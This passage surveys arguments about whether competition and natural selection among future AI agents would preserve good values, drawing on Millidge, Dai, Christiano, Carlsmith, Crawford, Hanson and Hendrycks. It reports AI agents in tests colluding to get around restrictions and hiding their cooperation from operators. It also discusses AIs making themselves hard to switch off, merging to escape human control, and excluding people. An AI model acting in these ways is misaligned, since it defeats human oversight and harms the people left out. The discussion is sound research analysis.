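Millidge points out that human values evolved under Malthusian competition. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours traits that hold groups together. Friendship and affection lead people to help each other, and anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. He also observes that intense competition has not left the oceans with a single dominant kind of plankton. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to counter it and its advantage shrinks, which biologists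 call frequency-dependent selection.

The plankton show that competition can preserve variety, but variety has little value if none of the variants has a life worth living. Human evolution is more relevant evidence, but it is a single case, and our ancestors lived in groups of roughly equal members and could not copy themselves. One reader of the talk objected that evolution could have produced tool-using, social omnivores with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

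Millidge accepts that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power and something to gain from working together. They need to communicate well and to remember how others have behaved. They must also lack the computing power to work out the best moment to cheat in every situation, since otherwise they would have no use for general rules such as "do not steal".

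AI agents might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could send each other their internal states without putting them into words. They could remember a betrayal indefinitely and inspect each other's code and thoughts for signs of deception. Millidge also thinks they might be wise enough to avoid wasteful wars.

Long lives and good memories help because they make the future count for more. Take the two settlers described earlier, who get 50 units each if both travel slowly and 20 each if both hurry, while one that hurries alone gets 70. Let them meet repeatedly, and let each respond to a single betrayal by hurrying for ever after. Hurrying then gains 20 units now and loses 30 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round each time, restraint pays when

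20 ≤ 30 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.4.

Two immortal agents would easily pass that threshold. But the calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. If an agent could disarm everyone else by cheating once, it would not have to fear retaliation in later rounds.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) argues that few agents would get that chance. The most powerful AI may be able to defeat any single rival but not several at once, and its rivals can see it pulling ahead. Millidge compares this to strategy games with several human players, who usually join forces against the leader. In those games, however, the players tend to end up in two evenly matched alliances that stay at war. Such alliances have little to spare for anything except growth and weapons, so a balance of power does not by itself suspend selection.

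As a way out, Millidge suggests a deal in which the AIs share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. Before signing, every agent would have a reason to sacrifice other things for power, because power would determine its share. That reason would remain after signing if the agents expected to renegotiate. The deal would therefore reduce competition most if they made it early and never reopened it.

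### Merging instead of bargaining

Agents could also avoid competing by merging into one agent. Millidge argues that ancient empires stopped growing largely because their rulers had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without unreliable subordinates to manage, minds might combine into much larger ones, as single cells once combined into animals. Members that began to reproduce for themselves would threaten the whole, a danger he calls "mind cancer". Distance would also limit how far a single mind could extend, because signals take minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the next star. Distant colonies would therefore have to think for themselves.

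The idea of merging is much older than the talk. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to companies that want to work together. Companies can trade, which requires haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which requires dealing with managers who serve their own interests. Two AIs could avoid most of these problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. They would have to verify its goals only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. A whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

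Minds that cannot merge might rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone did it. Dai noticed that this process could stop when only two groups were left, since nobody would remain to act as the third party.

The agents would have to choose the combined goal carefully. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staplers, both products take the same resources to make, and the combined goal gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staplers a weight of 0.4. If each extra item is always worth as much as the last, the merged AI does best by making only paperclips, and the second AI gets nothing in return for merging. If the value of each product instead grows as the logarithm of its quantity, the merged AI spends 60% of its resources on paperclips and 40% on staplers. In the first case, the agents could still protect both goals by fixing the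 division of resources in advance.

A complete merger would end selection between the parties, since they would no longer be separate. The values it preserved would depend on who joined. Millidge hopes that a growing mind would need widely appealing values to attract members, and cites the success of liberal societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A reader replied that broad appeal isn't necessary, because a merged mind could weight each member's values, whatever they are, by that member's bargaining power. For example, a mind devoted to paperclips could recruit an agent that likes staples and has 1% of the bargaining power by giving staples a weight of 1%.

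In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai drew two uncomfortable conclusions for people. First, AIs that could merge could keep the peace among themselves without the laws that protect human property. Hanson had hoped that they would rely on those laws, so that people could live comfortably on their savings. Second, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would make human control a competitive handicap.

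Merging may be impossible in practice. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post from 2023, argues that AIs may have no explicit goals that anyone could average. It compares reading another AI's code to reading a person's brain scan, which reveals little about the person's intentions without a much better understanding of brain scans. Dai, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, had already described an arrangement that doesn't require combining explicit goals. Copies of one AI, all obedient to the same person, could run a much larger part of the economy than any company does now. That would leave fewer competitors, but they would still have to understand one another well enough to make a treaty.

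### Cooperation that leaves people out

Several readers of Millidge's talk accepted that AIs might cooperate well but doubted that this would be good for anyone else. One imagined an economy of machines with reputations, alliances and something like affection, none of which extended to people or even to machines capable of feeling. Corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but a world of only corporations would be dead. Another reader pointed to how humans, who cooperate with each other, have treated other animals.

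Millidge conceded much of this in what is evidently his reply in the discussion. He still thought that cooperation might be a common outcome of competition, but agreed that it need not involve humans or produce values that people consider good. For example, in one version of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as Millidge summarises it, the leading AI forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and they split the world between them. David Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which advanced AI continues to respect human interests.

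An agreement among AIs could therefore suspend natural selection among its members without helping humans. Humans would benefit if they still had something to offer when the AIs negotiated, or if at least one powerful party cared about them and bargained on their behalf.

Another objection came from a critic in the same discussion, who distinguished friendship valued for its own sake from friendly behaviour that serves another purpose. People quickly drop habits that are no longer useful, as when someone switches to a better kind of calendar. Likewise, an AI that cooperated only because it benefited from doing so would turn on its allies once betrayal benefited it more. Millidge had imagined a similar possibility in the talk, with AIs that constantly calculate the best time to defect, though he added that it might be best never to do so.

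This is a serious objection to the hope that competition will produce real friendship, but a treaty can work without friendship. Suppose an agent gains 30 units by cheating undetected and loses 100 if caught. A purely calculating agent will then comply as long as the chance of detection is above 30/130, or about 23%. But this deterrent must hold permanently, even when a new technology makes cheating easier to hide or the other members become too weak to impose the penalty. Agents that also valued the treaty for its own sake could keep it going through such periods.

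### Whether AI agents will coordinate so well

Some writers in 2026 doubted that greater intelligence would bring better cooperation. Goedecke, in *Help peer*, argues that defection depends on incentives, and that clever agents may be especially quick to see reasons to defect. In one incident he discusses, AI agents being tested worked together to get around their restrictions. One agent reasoned that helping another would not benefit its own task, but that the group's efforts might produce a method it could use. Goedecke reads this as ordinary bargaining and concludes that such agents would fall into the same races to the bottom as people.

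Goedecke sees only two escapes. Either there is a single all-powerful agent, or all copies of a model regard themselves as one being and cannot imagine having conflicting goals. The second is close to Shulman's superorganism, and Goedecke doubts that developers are heading towards it. Developers' agents mostly give orders to subordinate agents and seldom work together as equals. Copies that trusted each other completely would also be vulnerable to any agent posing as one of them.

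*Liquid intelligence*, a 2026 forum post, offers a very different explanation of how AI agents come to help one another, but presents it as an unproven hypothesis. When another model's text doesn't obstruct an agent's task, the agent may absorb that text into its own work. A group of agents could then behave as one fragmented agent, which would explain why they helped each other without telling their human operators. If the hypothesis is correct, such agents might coordinate easily and still be bad at keeping a treaty, because they could absorb a cheat's suggestions as readily as an ally's.

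A paper from Google DeepMind, *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), attributes the problem to training. Developers mostly build agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once in use, the agents change the world, so what they learned in training no longer fits it. An AI trained this way could become extremely capable at solving tasks without learning how to agree with others on what to do together.

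Cooperation may therefore need deliberate training, but Goedecke does not show that it is impossible among agents with separate interests. If defection depends on incentives, inspections and penalties can prevent it by changing those incentives. Goedecke replies, following the writer Scott Alexander, that institutions can only slow a race to the bottom, because groups that restrain themselves eventually lose to groups that don't. That is a good objection to a treaty with powerful outsiders, but a much weaker one if every capable agent has joined, provided that the members can also deal with any new agents.

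## The view that far-sighted agents keep their values without an agreement

In 2013 Paul Christiano argued that far-sighted agents could keep their values without the agreement between rivals that treaties and mergers require. An agent that understands the competition it faces can do whatever a pure growth-seeker would do and still ultimately want something other than growth.

### The argument from patience

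Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first will gather resources as fast as the second, or help others block the second's expansion, and spend its share on happy people later, because starting on them now would let the second expand unopposed. Both agents have the same reasons to survive, grow and defend themselves. In the terms of the Price equation, their final aims don't covary with growth, so selection leaves their proportions unchanged.

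Selection does act on how much agents care about the distant future. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care how government looks in a hundred years will spend their political influence on that rather than on winning this year's disputes. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) quotes Christiano's summary: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Hanson predicts nearly the opposite in *On Evolved Values*, that our descendants will mainly value reproduction.

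Christiano was hopeful about where this would lead. People's wishes for themselves are mostly short-term, so he expected them to lose influence to wishes about what society should be like. He guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term aims would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, judged by those values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

The argument rests on four premises:

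- Agents plan far enough ahead to see what competition requires of them.
- They can pass on their aims intact, to their later selves and to successors, at little or no cost.
- The winning strategy is open to all of them on equal terms, and its gains can serve any aim.
- The agents who care most about the future want good things for it.

The claim that selection is neutral among far-sighted agents depends only on the first three. The last matters for the further hope that the future will be good.

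### Why animals and organisations look different

If patient agents win out whatever their aims, it seems odd that living things are so preoccupied with food, sex and offspring. Christiano answers that animals do not plan backwards from distant goals. A rabbit cannot decide to have many young now so that its descendants can do something else in a thousand years. Evolution could make rabbits multiply only by giving them immediate drives that lead to offspring.

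People can plan further ahead, but they cannot pass on their aims reliably. Children raised to serve a cause may grow up to prefer other causes. Organisations have similar trouble. A company that values expansion for its own sake finds it easy to expand, while a charity that sees expansion only as a means tends to compromise its purpose as it grows. Over decades, the charity's values also drift toward those of the people it can hire.

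Software might escape both limits. An AI agent could work out a plan from a distant goal and then copy that goal exactly into its successors. Christiano thought the ability to copy goals exactly was perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring.

Even so, competition would continue. If every agent copies the growth-seekers, they all multiply, and their wages still fall toward subsistence. If the bloc described earlier, which grew 3% a year while its rival grew 4%, had reinvested everything for 455 years, it would have finished with 81 times as much to spend. But during those years, nobody in the bloc would have enjoyed any of the things it valued. Under Christiano's argument, eudaemonic agents can therefore keep their aims, but they can enjoy what they value only once competition eases, perhaps because every reachable resource has an owner who can hold it.

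### Stealing a rival's strategy

In 2019 Christiano named the idea the "strategy-stealing assumption", after an argument in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as though the opponent had started, because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof doesn't require anyone to specify the stolen strategy.

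The strategy-stealing assumption applies this reasoning to influence over the future. Suppose AIs with alien aims control 1% of the world's resources, while people with helpful AIs control the other 99%. People can use each equally large share of their resources to copy whatever the alien AIs do to gain influence, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano offered this as a starting point and listed ways it could fail.

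Biological humans could be very poor at the work themselves and still have competitive AIs earn and fight on their behalf. Carlsmith compares them to a parent who hires a security guard to protect a child. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. Dai objected that a person who must approve an AI's plans may be unable to recognise a subtle strategy, let alone copy it. An AI that waits for approval would then lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that helpful AIs should act on what people would want on reflection, which includes gaining influence in ways those people could not have thought of.

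### What markets select for

Economists have proved something close to Christiano's claim for investors. In the 1950s, Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition would drive out firms that failed to make profits. Economists later asked whether markets also drive out investors with false beliefs. An early result showed that investors who forecast accurately but followed the wrong rules for saving and investing could lose to less accurate ones. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, modeled investors who choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the rest.

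Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every allocation that is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. In such an allocation, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives. A discount factor is the number, between 0 and 1, by which an investor multiplies the value of anything that arrives one period later. A draft by the same economists, *The Market Organism* (2006), combines the two in a survival index:

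survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, p is the true probability of each event, and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. An investor whose index is lower than another's eventually consumes almost nothing. The index doesn't include how much an investor enjoys extra consumption or fears risk, so neither affects survival.

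Consider two investors with equal wealth and correct beliefs, whose discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The best plan for such an investor is to consume a fraction 1 − β of wealth each period and reinvest the rest. The patient one consumes 1% and the other 2%, so the ratio of their wealth grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 each period. It reaches 99 to 1 after

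ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 4.595 / 0.01015 ≈ 453 periods.

The patient investor consumes less than the impatient one for the first 68 periods, because an investor who spends wealth at half the rate needs twice as much of it to consume the same amount.

Patience can also make up for small errors in belief. Suppose the investors bet on a fair coin and the patient one thinks heads has a 55% chance. That error lowers the patient investor's index by about 0.005, which is less than the 0.010 advantage from patience, so the patient investor still takes over. If the patient investor thinks the chance is 60%, the index falls by about 0.020 and the impatient investor wins. Predicting correctly, which is what foresight ordinarily means, therefore matters as well as caring about the future.

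The theorem needs strong assumptions. Its investors trade a given supply of a single good, and there is no theft or copying of investors. Markets must also be complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains that in incomplete markets, irrational optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that sensible investors choose to consume more now and save less. This choice is rational, but it slowly eliminates the investors who make it. Blume and Easley also describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that face random losses. A firm that maximises expected profit for its owners keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt it. An agent that regularly withdrew its surplus to spend on what it valued would run the same risk.

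Total resources must also stay bounded, or at least not grow too fast. This assumption matters a great deal for an economy of AIs. Suppose the patient investor's appetite fades quickly, so that doubling its consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter. For the impatient investor, with logarithmic utility, doubling cuts it only to a half. If the supply of goods is constant, the patient investor wins as before. If the supply is multiplied by g each period, the investor with the larger value of β/g^γ wins, where γ measures how fast appetite fades and is 2 for the patient investor and 1 for the other. The impatient investor therefore wins whenever

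0.98/g > 0.99/g², which means g > 0.99/0.98, or growth above about 1% a period.

The patient investor expects to be rich later and so sees less reason to save now. At 2% growth its consumption still rises by about 1.5% a period, but its share of the total falls toward zero. Selection among far-sighted agents would then favour insatiable aims over modest ones. An agent that always wants more of something, such as happy people or paperclips, has a γ close to zero and does well in a fast-growing economy. An equally patient agent that would be content with a garden and good company does badly.

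### When others can see what an agent wants

In these markets, investors respond to prices and don't need to know one another's aims, but agents that bargain or fight care what their rivals want. Economists study such cases by separating preferences, which determine what an agent does, from material payoffs, which determine how many successors it has. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used this method to show that the outcome of selection depends heavily on whether agents can see each other's preferences.

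The two settlers described earlier illustrate these results. Each gets 50 units if both travel slowly and 20 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. If preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, an agent that likes to travel slowly gets 10 units less than a hurrier would when it meets a hurrier, and 20 less when it meets a slow traveller. It therefore does worse in any mixture of the two. In general, when preferences are hidden, an outcome is stable only if no agent could get a higher material payoff by acting differently on its own.

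If preferences are visible, an agent can travel slowly with those who share its preference for restraint and hurry with everyone else. It gets 50 units when it meets its own kind and 20 when it meets an agent that always hurries. Agents that always hurry get 20 from every meeting. Restraint therefore spreads, and the stable outcome must be efficient, which here means 50 each. Even a little visibility may be enough to upset a wasteful equilibrium. If restrained agents recognise each other in only one meeting in ten, and hurry whenever they are unsure, they average 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 units with their own kind, which is still more than 20. However, an agent that could fake the signs of restraint and then hurry would get 70, so agents must be able to see each other's real preferences.

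Restraint can also survive when agents' preferences are hidden, if agents meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this case in 2013 and found that selection favours a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality, in which an agent gives some weight to what it would get if the other acted the same way. The stable weight equals the degree to which agents meet their own kind. Suppose a rare hurrier appears among slow-travelling settlers and a fraction r of its meetings are with other hurriers. It earns 20r + 70(1 − r) on average, which is less than the slow travellers' 50 when r is above 0.4. Copies of one program might meet each other far more often than that.

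The result for hidden preferences partly supports Christiano's view. An agent that always makes the most profitable move survives regardless of its ultimate goals, and only preferences that change its moves put it at a disadvantage. But AIs may be able to inspect one another, in which case an agent's goals would also affect how rivals treat it. An agent that visibly values fair dealing would attract partners, but a ruthless rival could coerce an agent that visibly loves vulnerable people by threatening those people.

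### Locust-like values

Carlsmith accepts that strategy-stealing makes sense for a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer, since they differ only in what they do with the resources at the end. But he disputes the premise that the winning strategy's gains can serve any aim, because the best strategy might require destroying the resources that everyone except a locust wants to keep.

His example is a fleet that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it to reach the next one 1% faster. How much this helps depends on where the competitors start. If the fleet and a more careful rival set out from the same place, the fleet reaches every galaxy first, and the rival gets none. If they start from opposite ends of a long row and nobody can seize a settled galaxy, the fleet gets only about 50.2% of the row (1.01/2.01).

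Suppose a careful fleet and the locusts start from the same place, and burning uses up 90% of a galaxy. If the careful fleet copied the locusts, it would get half the galaxies with a tenth of each left, or 5% of everything. That is better than nothing, but two careful fleets that agreed to travel slowly could have had 50% each. In the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith adds that those who mind the waste are in the worse bargaining position because, unlike the locusts, they have something to lose by racing.

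When a listener asked whether such failures might hurt bad agents as easily as good ones, Carlsmith acknowledged that the test is very demanding, because strategy-stealing fails if even one conceivable set of values has an advantage. He admitted that choosing the rival's values to suit the argument was a bit of a cheat, since agents that want to waste galaxies for the sake of it might never arise. Alchian made a similar point about firms when he observed that the fastest of the actual runners wins a race, even if they all loaf. Carlsmith also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A.

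A milder version of the problem could arise without anyone deliberately creating an agent with locust-like values. Agents seek power as a means to other ends, and an agent that comes to value power slightly for its own sake may gain a small advantage. Repeated selection could then gradually push a population toward locust-like values. This undermines both the premise that agents can keep their aims intact and the premise about equal terms.

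The usual remedy is to prevent or contain such values. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith says agents might be able to agree to do this while no powerful locusts exist, although the restrictions involved disturb him. If prevention requires such an agreement, far-sighted agents can do without one only where locusts are unlikely or weak.

The loss would also be smaller if a world of locusts contained things worth having. Carlsmith notes that real competitors would have to build spaceships and understand the universe, so they would be highly intelligent. They might also be conscious, if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He finds it harder to believe that kindness to the weak would survive.

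Millidge is more hopeful, since human values themselves came out of Malthusian competition. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith answers with an analogy in which a small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process went this far, but it has no reason to create a big fish. Likewise, even if past competition produced someone's values, further competition need not serve those values.

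### Constraints, dependants and time to think

Carlsmith lists several other disadvantages that good values might have. An agent with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal when its rivals would do both. If the most efficient political system relies on exploited workers, an agent that cares about them cannot adopt it without causing the harm it wants to avoid. An agent responsible for frail biological humans has a weakness that its rivals lack. Some values may also be easier to talk people into than others. If any of these disadvantages is real, agents cannot all follow the winning strategy on equal terms.

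Whether such a disadvantage is fatal depends on whether it compounds. Suppose that protecting today's human population takes 1% of an agent's income, and that the cost stays fixed while the income doubles ten times. The cost is then about 0.001% of income, too little to matter unless a rival can use those people as hostages. An economic system that grows more slowly than its rivals every year because it treats workers decently is a greater worry, since even a small gap in growth rates eventually reduces its share to almost nothing. Refusing to lie could help or hurt an agent. The agent loses some opportunities, but if others can see that it refuses to lie, they may offer it deals that they would not offer a liar.

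An agent that pauses to reflect loses part of its share of resources only once, but the loss can be enormous. Suppose two agents have equal resources and grow 4% a year, and one of them stops growing for ten years to consider what it really wants. Its share falls from 50% to about 40% and then stays there. If both agents instead double their resources every four weeks, the one that pauses for a year misses 13 doublings and is left with about one part in eight thousand of the total. The natural solution is for the agent to let trustworthy AIs manage its resources while it thinks. This works for decisions that can wait, but not if the agent must decide at once whether to launch probes to distant galaxies because less reflective rivals may claim them first.

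In a comment on the talk, one of Carlsmith's readers suggested a more drastic way strategy-stealing could fail. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a different state, a process called vacuum decay. An agent that could trigger this might destroy everything with very few resources. Strategy-stealing is supposed to give good agents influence in proportion to what they own, but that doesn't protect them if someone with a millionth of the resources can destroy the rest. Copying the technology would not protect them either.

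### Fanatics and cautious altruists

Crawford's paper is about the hope that patience will make the future good. It uses a version of the earlier rule for how a group's share of a population changes. If long-term altruists begin as 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than people who care only about the short term, they make up about 10% after five years and 60% after ten.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible for it. This contradicts the premise that the agents who care most about the future want good things for it. In one run, altruists start at 1% with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20% and then declines as the fanatics take over.

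The growth rates are assumptions, and Crawford grants that no fanatical movement is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. His appendix contains a case in which the altruists do well even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster, because the outcome depends on long-run averages. Ten fanatical groups take turns at a rate of 2 and otherwise have a rate of 0.8, so each averages 0.92, while the altruists stay at 1.5. Crawford thinks nobody knows how the averages will compare in reality. Careful altruism appeals to people in peaceful times, but fanatical movements offer identity and certainty in a crisis, and they hesitate less to use new technology or violence.

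Fanatics would be a problem even if selection were perfectly neutral. Neutrality means that far-sighted agents keep the shares they start with, so a fanatical group that starts with 20% of the resources would still have 20% at the end. On Christiano's argument, the starting proportions matter a great deal, and selection improves them only by removing the impatient.

Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings more influence over it. People who think carefully about the long term have reasons to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how likely they are to change their minds about what is good. A person with short-term aims, such as a ruler who reshapes institutions to stay in office, may change the distant future without thinking about it.

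This objection is strongest while an early choice could fix the future permanently. Over a long competition, an agent that keeps saving but doesn't seize power may lose little. But patient agents benefit from saving only while the market's rules last, and someone less patient could overturn those rules.

Finally, Crawford points out that agents with good intentions and complete control could still fail. They might build AIs that do not share their values, or build AIs that do and later find they no longer endorse those values.

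### Whether keeping one's values costs anything

Other objections question whether agents can preserve their aims with little effort. An agent that wants happy people in a thousand years must check that each new version of itself still wants them. An agent that only wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, can skip most of these checks, so it can copy itself more freely and try new designs sooner. Carlsmith includes this objection on his list. It would mean that an agent's values still affect how well it competes, even if every agent planned perfectly.

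Suppose a careful bloc gives up a hundredth of its growth to check its successors, so it grows 3.96% a year and its aims never change. A careless bloc grows 4% a year, but each year a thousandth of its wealth passes to successors with new aims. The wealth behind any one set of aims in the careless bloc therefore grows only about 3.9% a year (1.04 × 0.999), so the careful bloc's values outlast each of those sets. But the careless bloc as a whole grows faster. If the careful bloc starts with 90% of all resources, its share falls to 10% after about 11,400 years, or roughly 50 years if the economy doubles every four weeks. Most resources would then belong to agents whose mix of aims keeps changing, and selection could act on that mix.

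Greater intelligence would not remove this pressure, because even very capable minds could fail to discover what is good or to want it. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes a mind more powerful. Selection for power would generally produce good mathematicians, but some might have a blind spot for that branch, or know the truth and ignore it. The same could happen with moral knowledge if acting on it put a mind at any competitive disadvantage.

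The strength of the pressure depends on how much time and effort it takes to check that a new design keeps an agent's values. If agents can store a goal separately from the rest of the mind and copy it exactly, checking takes almost no effort and Christiano's premise is nearly true. Present AI systems are not built this way, because their aims, so far as they have any, are spread through the same trained network as their other abilities. Checking is also likely to be hardest for a new kind of mind that is expected to be much more capable, because nobody has experience of what such a mind will come to want. An agent that adopts the new design without waiting for a check gets a head start, which can bring the largest gains where unclaimed resources are plentiful.

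## The view that selection returns and that stopping it costs too much

An agent that skips the checks on its successors gets a head start, and Hanson expects agents with advantages of this kind to win in the end. Christiano thought competition would favour patience without changing agents' aims, but Hanson thinks it will eventually replace every other aim with reproduction. He sees only one way to prevent this, and doesn't think the benefit would justify the drawbacks.

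### Descendants who know they want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that evolution favours brains with habits that lead to more descendants in the long run. Humans have a jumble of such habits and desires, which they barely understand. A taste for sugar, for example, led people to good food when sweet things were rare, but makes them ill now that sugar is cheap. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to produce them in each new environment. Hanson therefore expects further evolution to give our descendants, biological or artificial, this simple, explicit goal. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

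These descendants would have plenty of foresight and would understand natural selection, but they would favor it. Foresight gives an agent a reason to resist selection only if the agent wants something that selection would remove, and Hanson claims that such agents will become a shrinking share of the population.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to culture. Someone who promotes the colour purple may see it spread for a while. But if the habits that lead people to promote purple spread more slowly than rival habits, the promoters will dwindle, and eventually purple will too. Altruism has the same problem. A person who builds a useful bridge and has fewer descendants as a result helps people today, but leaves fewer people in the future inclined to build bridges. He asks whether civilization is better off with more such acts now and fewer later.

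One reader replied that human culture has varied far more than human genes and has changed much faster than genetic evolution could explain, so a habit can spread by example to people who aren't the bridge-builder's children. Hanson can count this as a kind of reproduction, but it weakens the link between a person's aims and how their lineage fares. The link could be tighter for AI agents that copy their goals exactly into their successors. Christiano hoped exact copying would protect values, but it would also give selection something stable to act on.

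### Why rules change only what wins

Suppose a world government licenses agents to copy themselves only if they make music. After many generations, nearly every agent will make music. Hanson would expect them to do it to get the licence, and to stop if they found an easier way to get one, such as influencing the officials. Selection would similarly favour agents who pleased the ruler under an autocracy, or the mob in a society where mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms.

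If whole communities or work teams reproduce together, selection acts on those groups too, and Hanson expects their members to value the reproduction of both the group and its parts.

Someone who only wants music to exist might be content with the licensing scheme. In a note added to the essay, Hanson concedes that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the agents who reproduce most might also do most for another set of values. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are meant to create such an equilibrium. Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long, and thinks the equilibrium might drift toward supporting other values. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how long institutions can redirect selection than about whether they can do it at all.

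### What colonists spend at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) had already modelled a setting where no institution redirects selection: a wave of settlement spreading between stars. Small craft called seeds land at a star and grow a colony, which launches more seeds. Hanson assumed that colonies make their own decisions, that their values vary or can mutate, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first to arrive gets the star. After enough time, the colonists at the front will be the descendants of those who travelled fastest.

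The expected number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for a launch site, C is the price of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Selection at the front favours whatever strategy gives the highest average speed, counting the time spent growing at each star as well as the time in flight. The strategy must also keep G at 1 or more, since a line with a lower G would die out.

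Suppose a colony doubles its resources every year and launches its seeds once it has the resources to build 1,000, of which two survive on average. A rival launches a year earlier with 500 seeds, of which one survives on average. The rival's line doesn't grow in number, but it gains a year at every star. The front therefore speeds up until each colony has, on average, only one surviving successor. Frontier colonies grow enormously and then use nearly all their resources on seeds that perish on the way.

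Colonies would also spend heavily on making their seeds tough. If the danger per mile is constant and only one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives a journey, a seed that is twice as hard to destroy has a one in a million chance, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on it. A colony that kept back resources for art or leisure would have to launch later or with fewer or flimsier seeds, and would fall behind.

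Hanson compared the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would likewise pass over resources that can't support rapid growth. He hoped this might explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight even if a wave of settlers once passed this way. Agents who want to live well could also follow the wave and settle on the resources it left behind. Hanson assumed that colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and rush to catch up, but he admitted that he had hardly considered slower waves with different preferences.

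Hanson also left out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies. He made these central in a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), where he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can use selection to predict what animals do because genes, creatures and tribes coordinate only locally.

The effect of selection also depends on how many generations it acts over. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so they go through many generations. Settlers who made much longer flights would go through only a few. If a wasteful strategy gained 1% on a thrifty one in each generation, it would gain about 10% over ten generations and nearly 21,000-fold over a thousand. Founders who wanted their values to last could therefore choose long flights, as long as nobody making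 short hops overtook them.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI agents

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument about the AI agents that companies and armies might soon build. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition may make natural selection the main influence on how AI develops. By "selfish" he means spreading one's own traits at the expense of others, which requires no malice or even intention. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense.

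Hendrycks thinks AI agents will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. They will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new versions on old ones, and some versions will spread more widely than others. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options. If those options are profitable, other companies will copy it. An agent that makes itself hard to switch off, perhaps by making a firm unable to work without it, is also more likely to survive into the next generation.

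Selection sometimes produces altruism, but Hendrycks argues that the usual conditions for it don't hold between AIs and people. Animals help those who may later help them, but advanced AIs would have little to gain from people. Animals also help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Selection can also favour groups whose members help each other, but it would favour including people only if groups of AIs and people outperformed groups of AIs alone. These conditions could all hold among AIs, so they might cooperate with one another and exclude people.

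Hendrycks also imagines AIs that can edit their own values. Those that choose to value their own spread above everything else would outcompete the rest, which is essentially Hanson's prediction. But Hendrycks doesn't think this is inevitable, since unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. He adds that AIs would have their own reasons to want the process stopped, because they could get stuck in conflicts like those between predators and prey, which evolve ever better claws, shells and toxins, often without either side ending up better off.

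### Breeders, strays and deceivers

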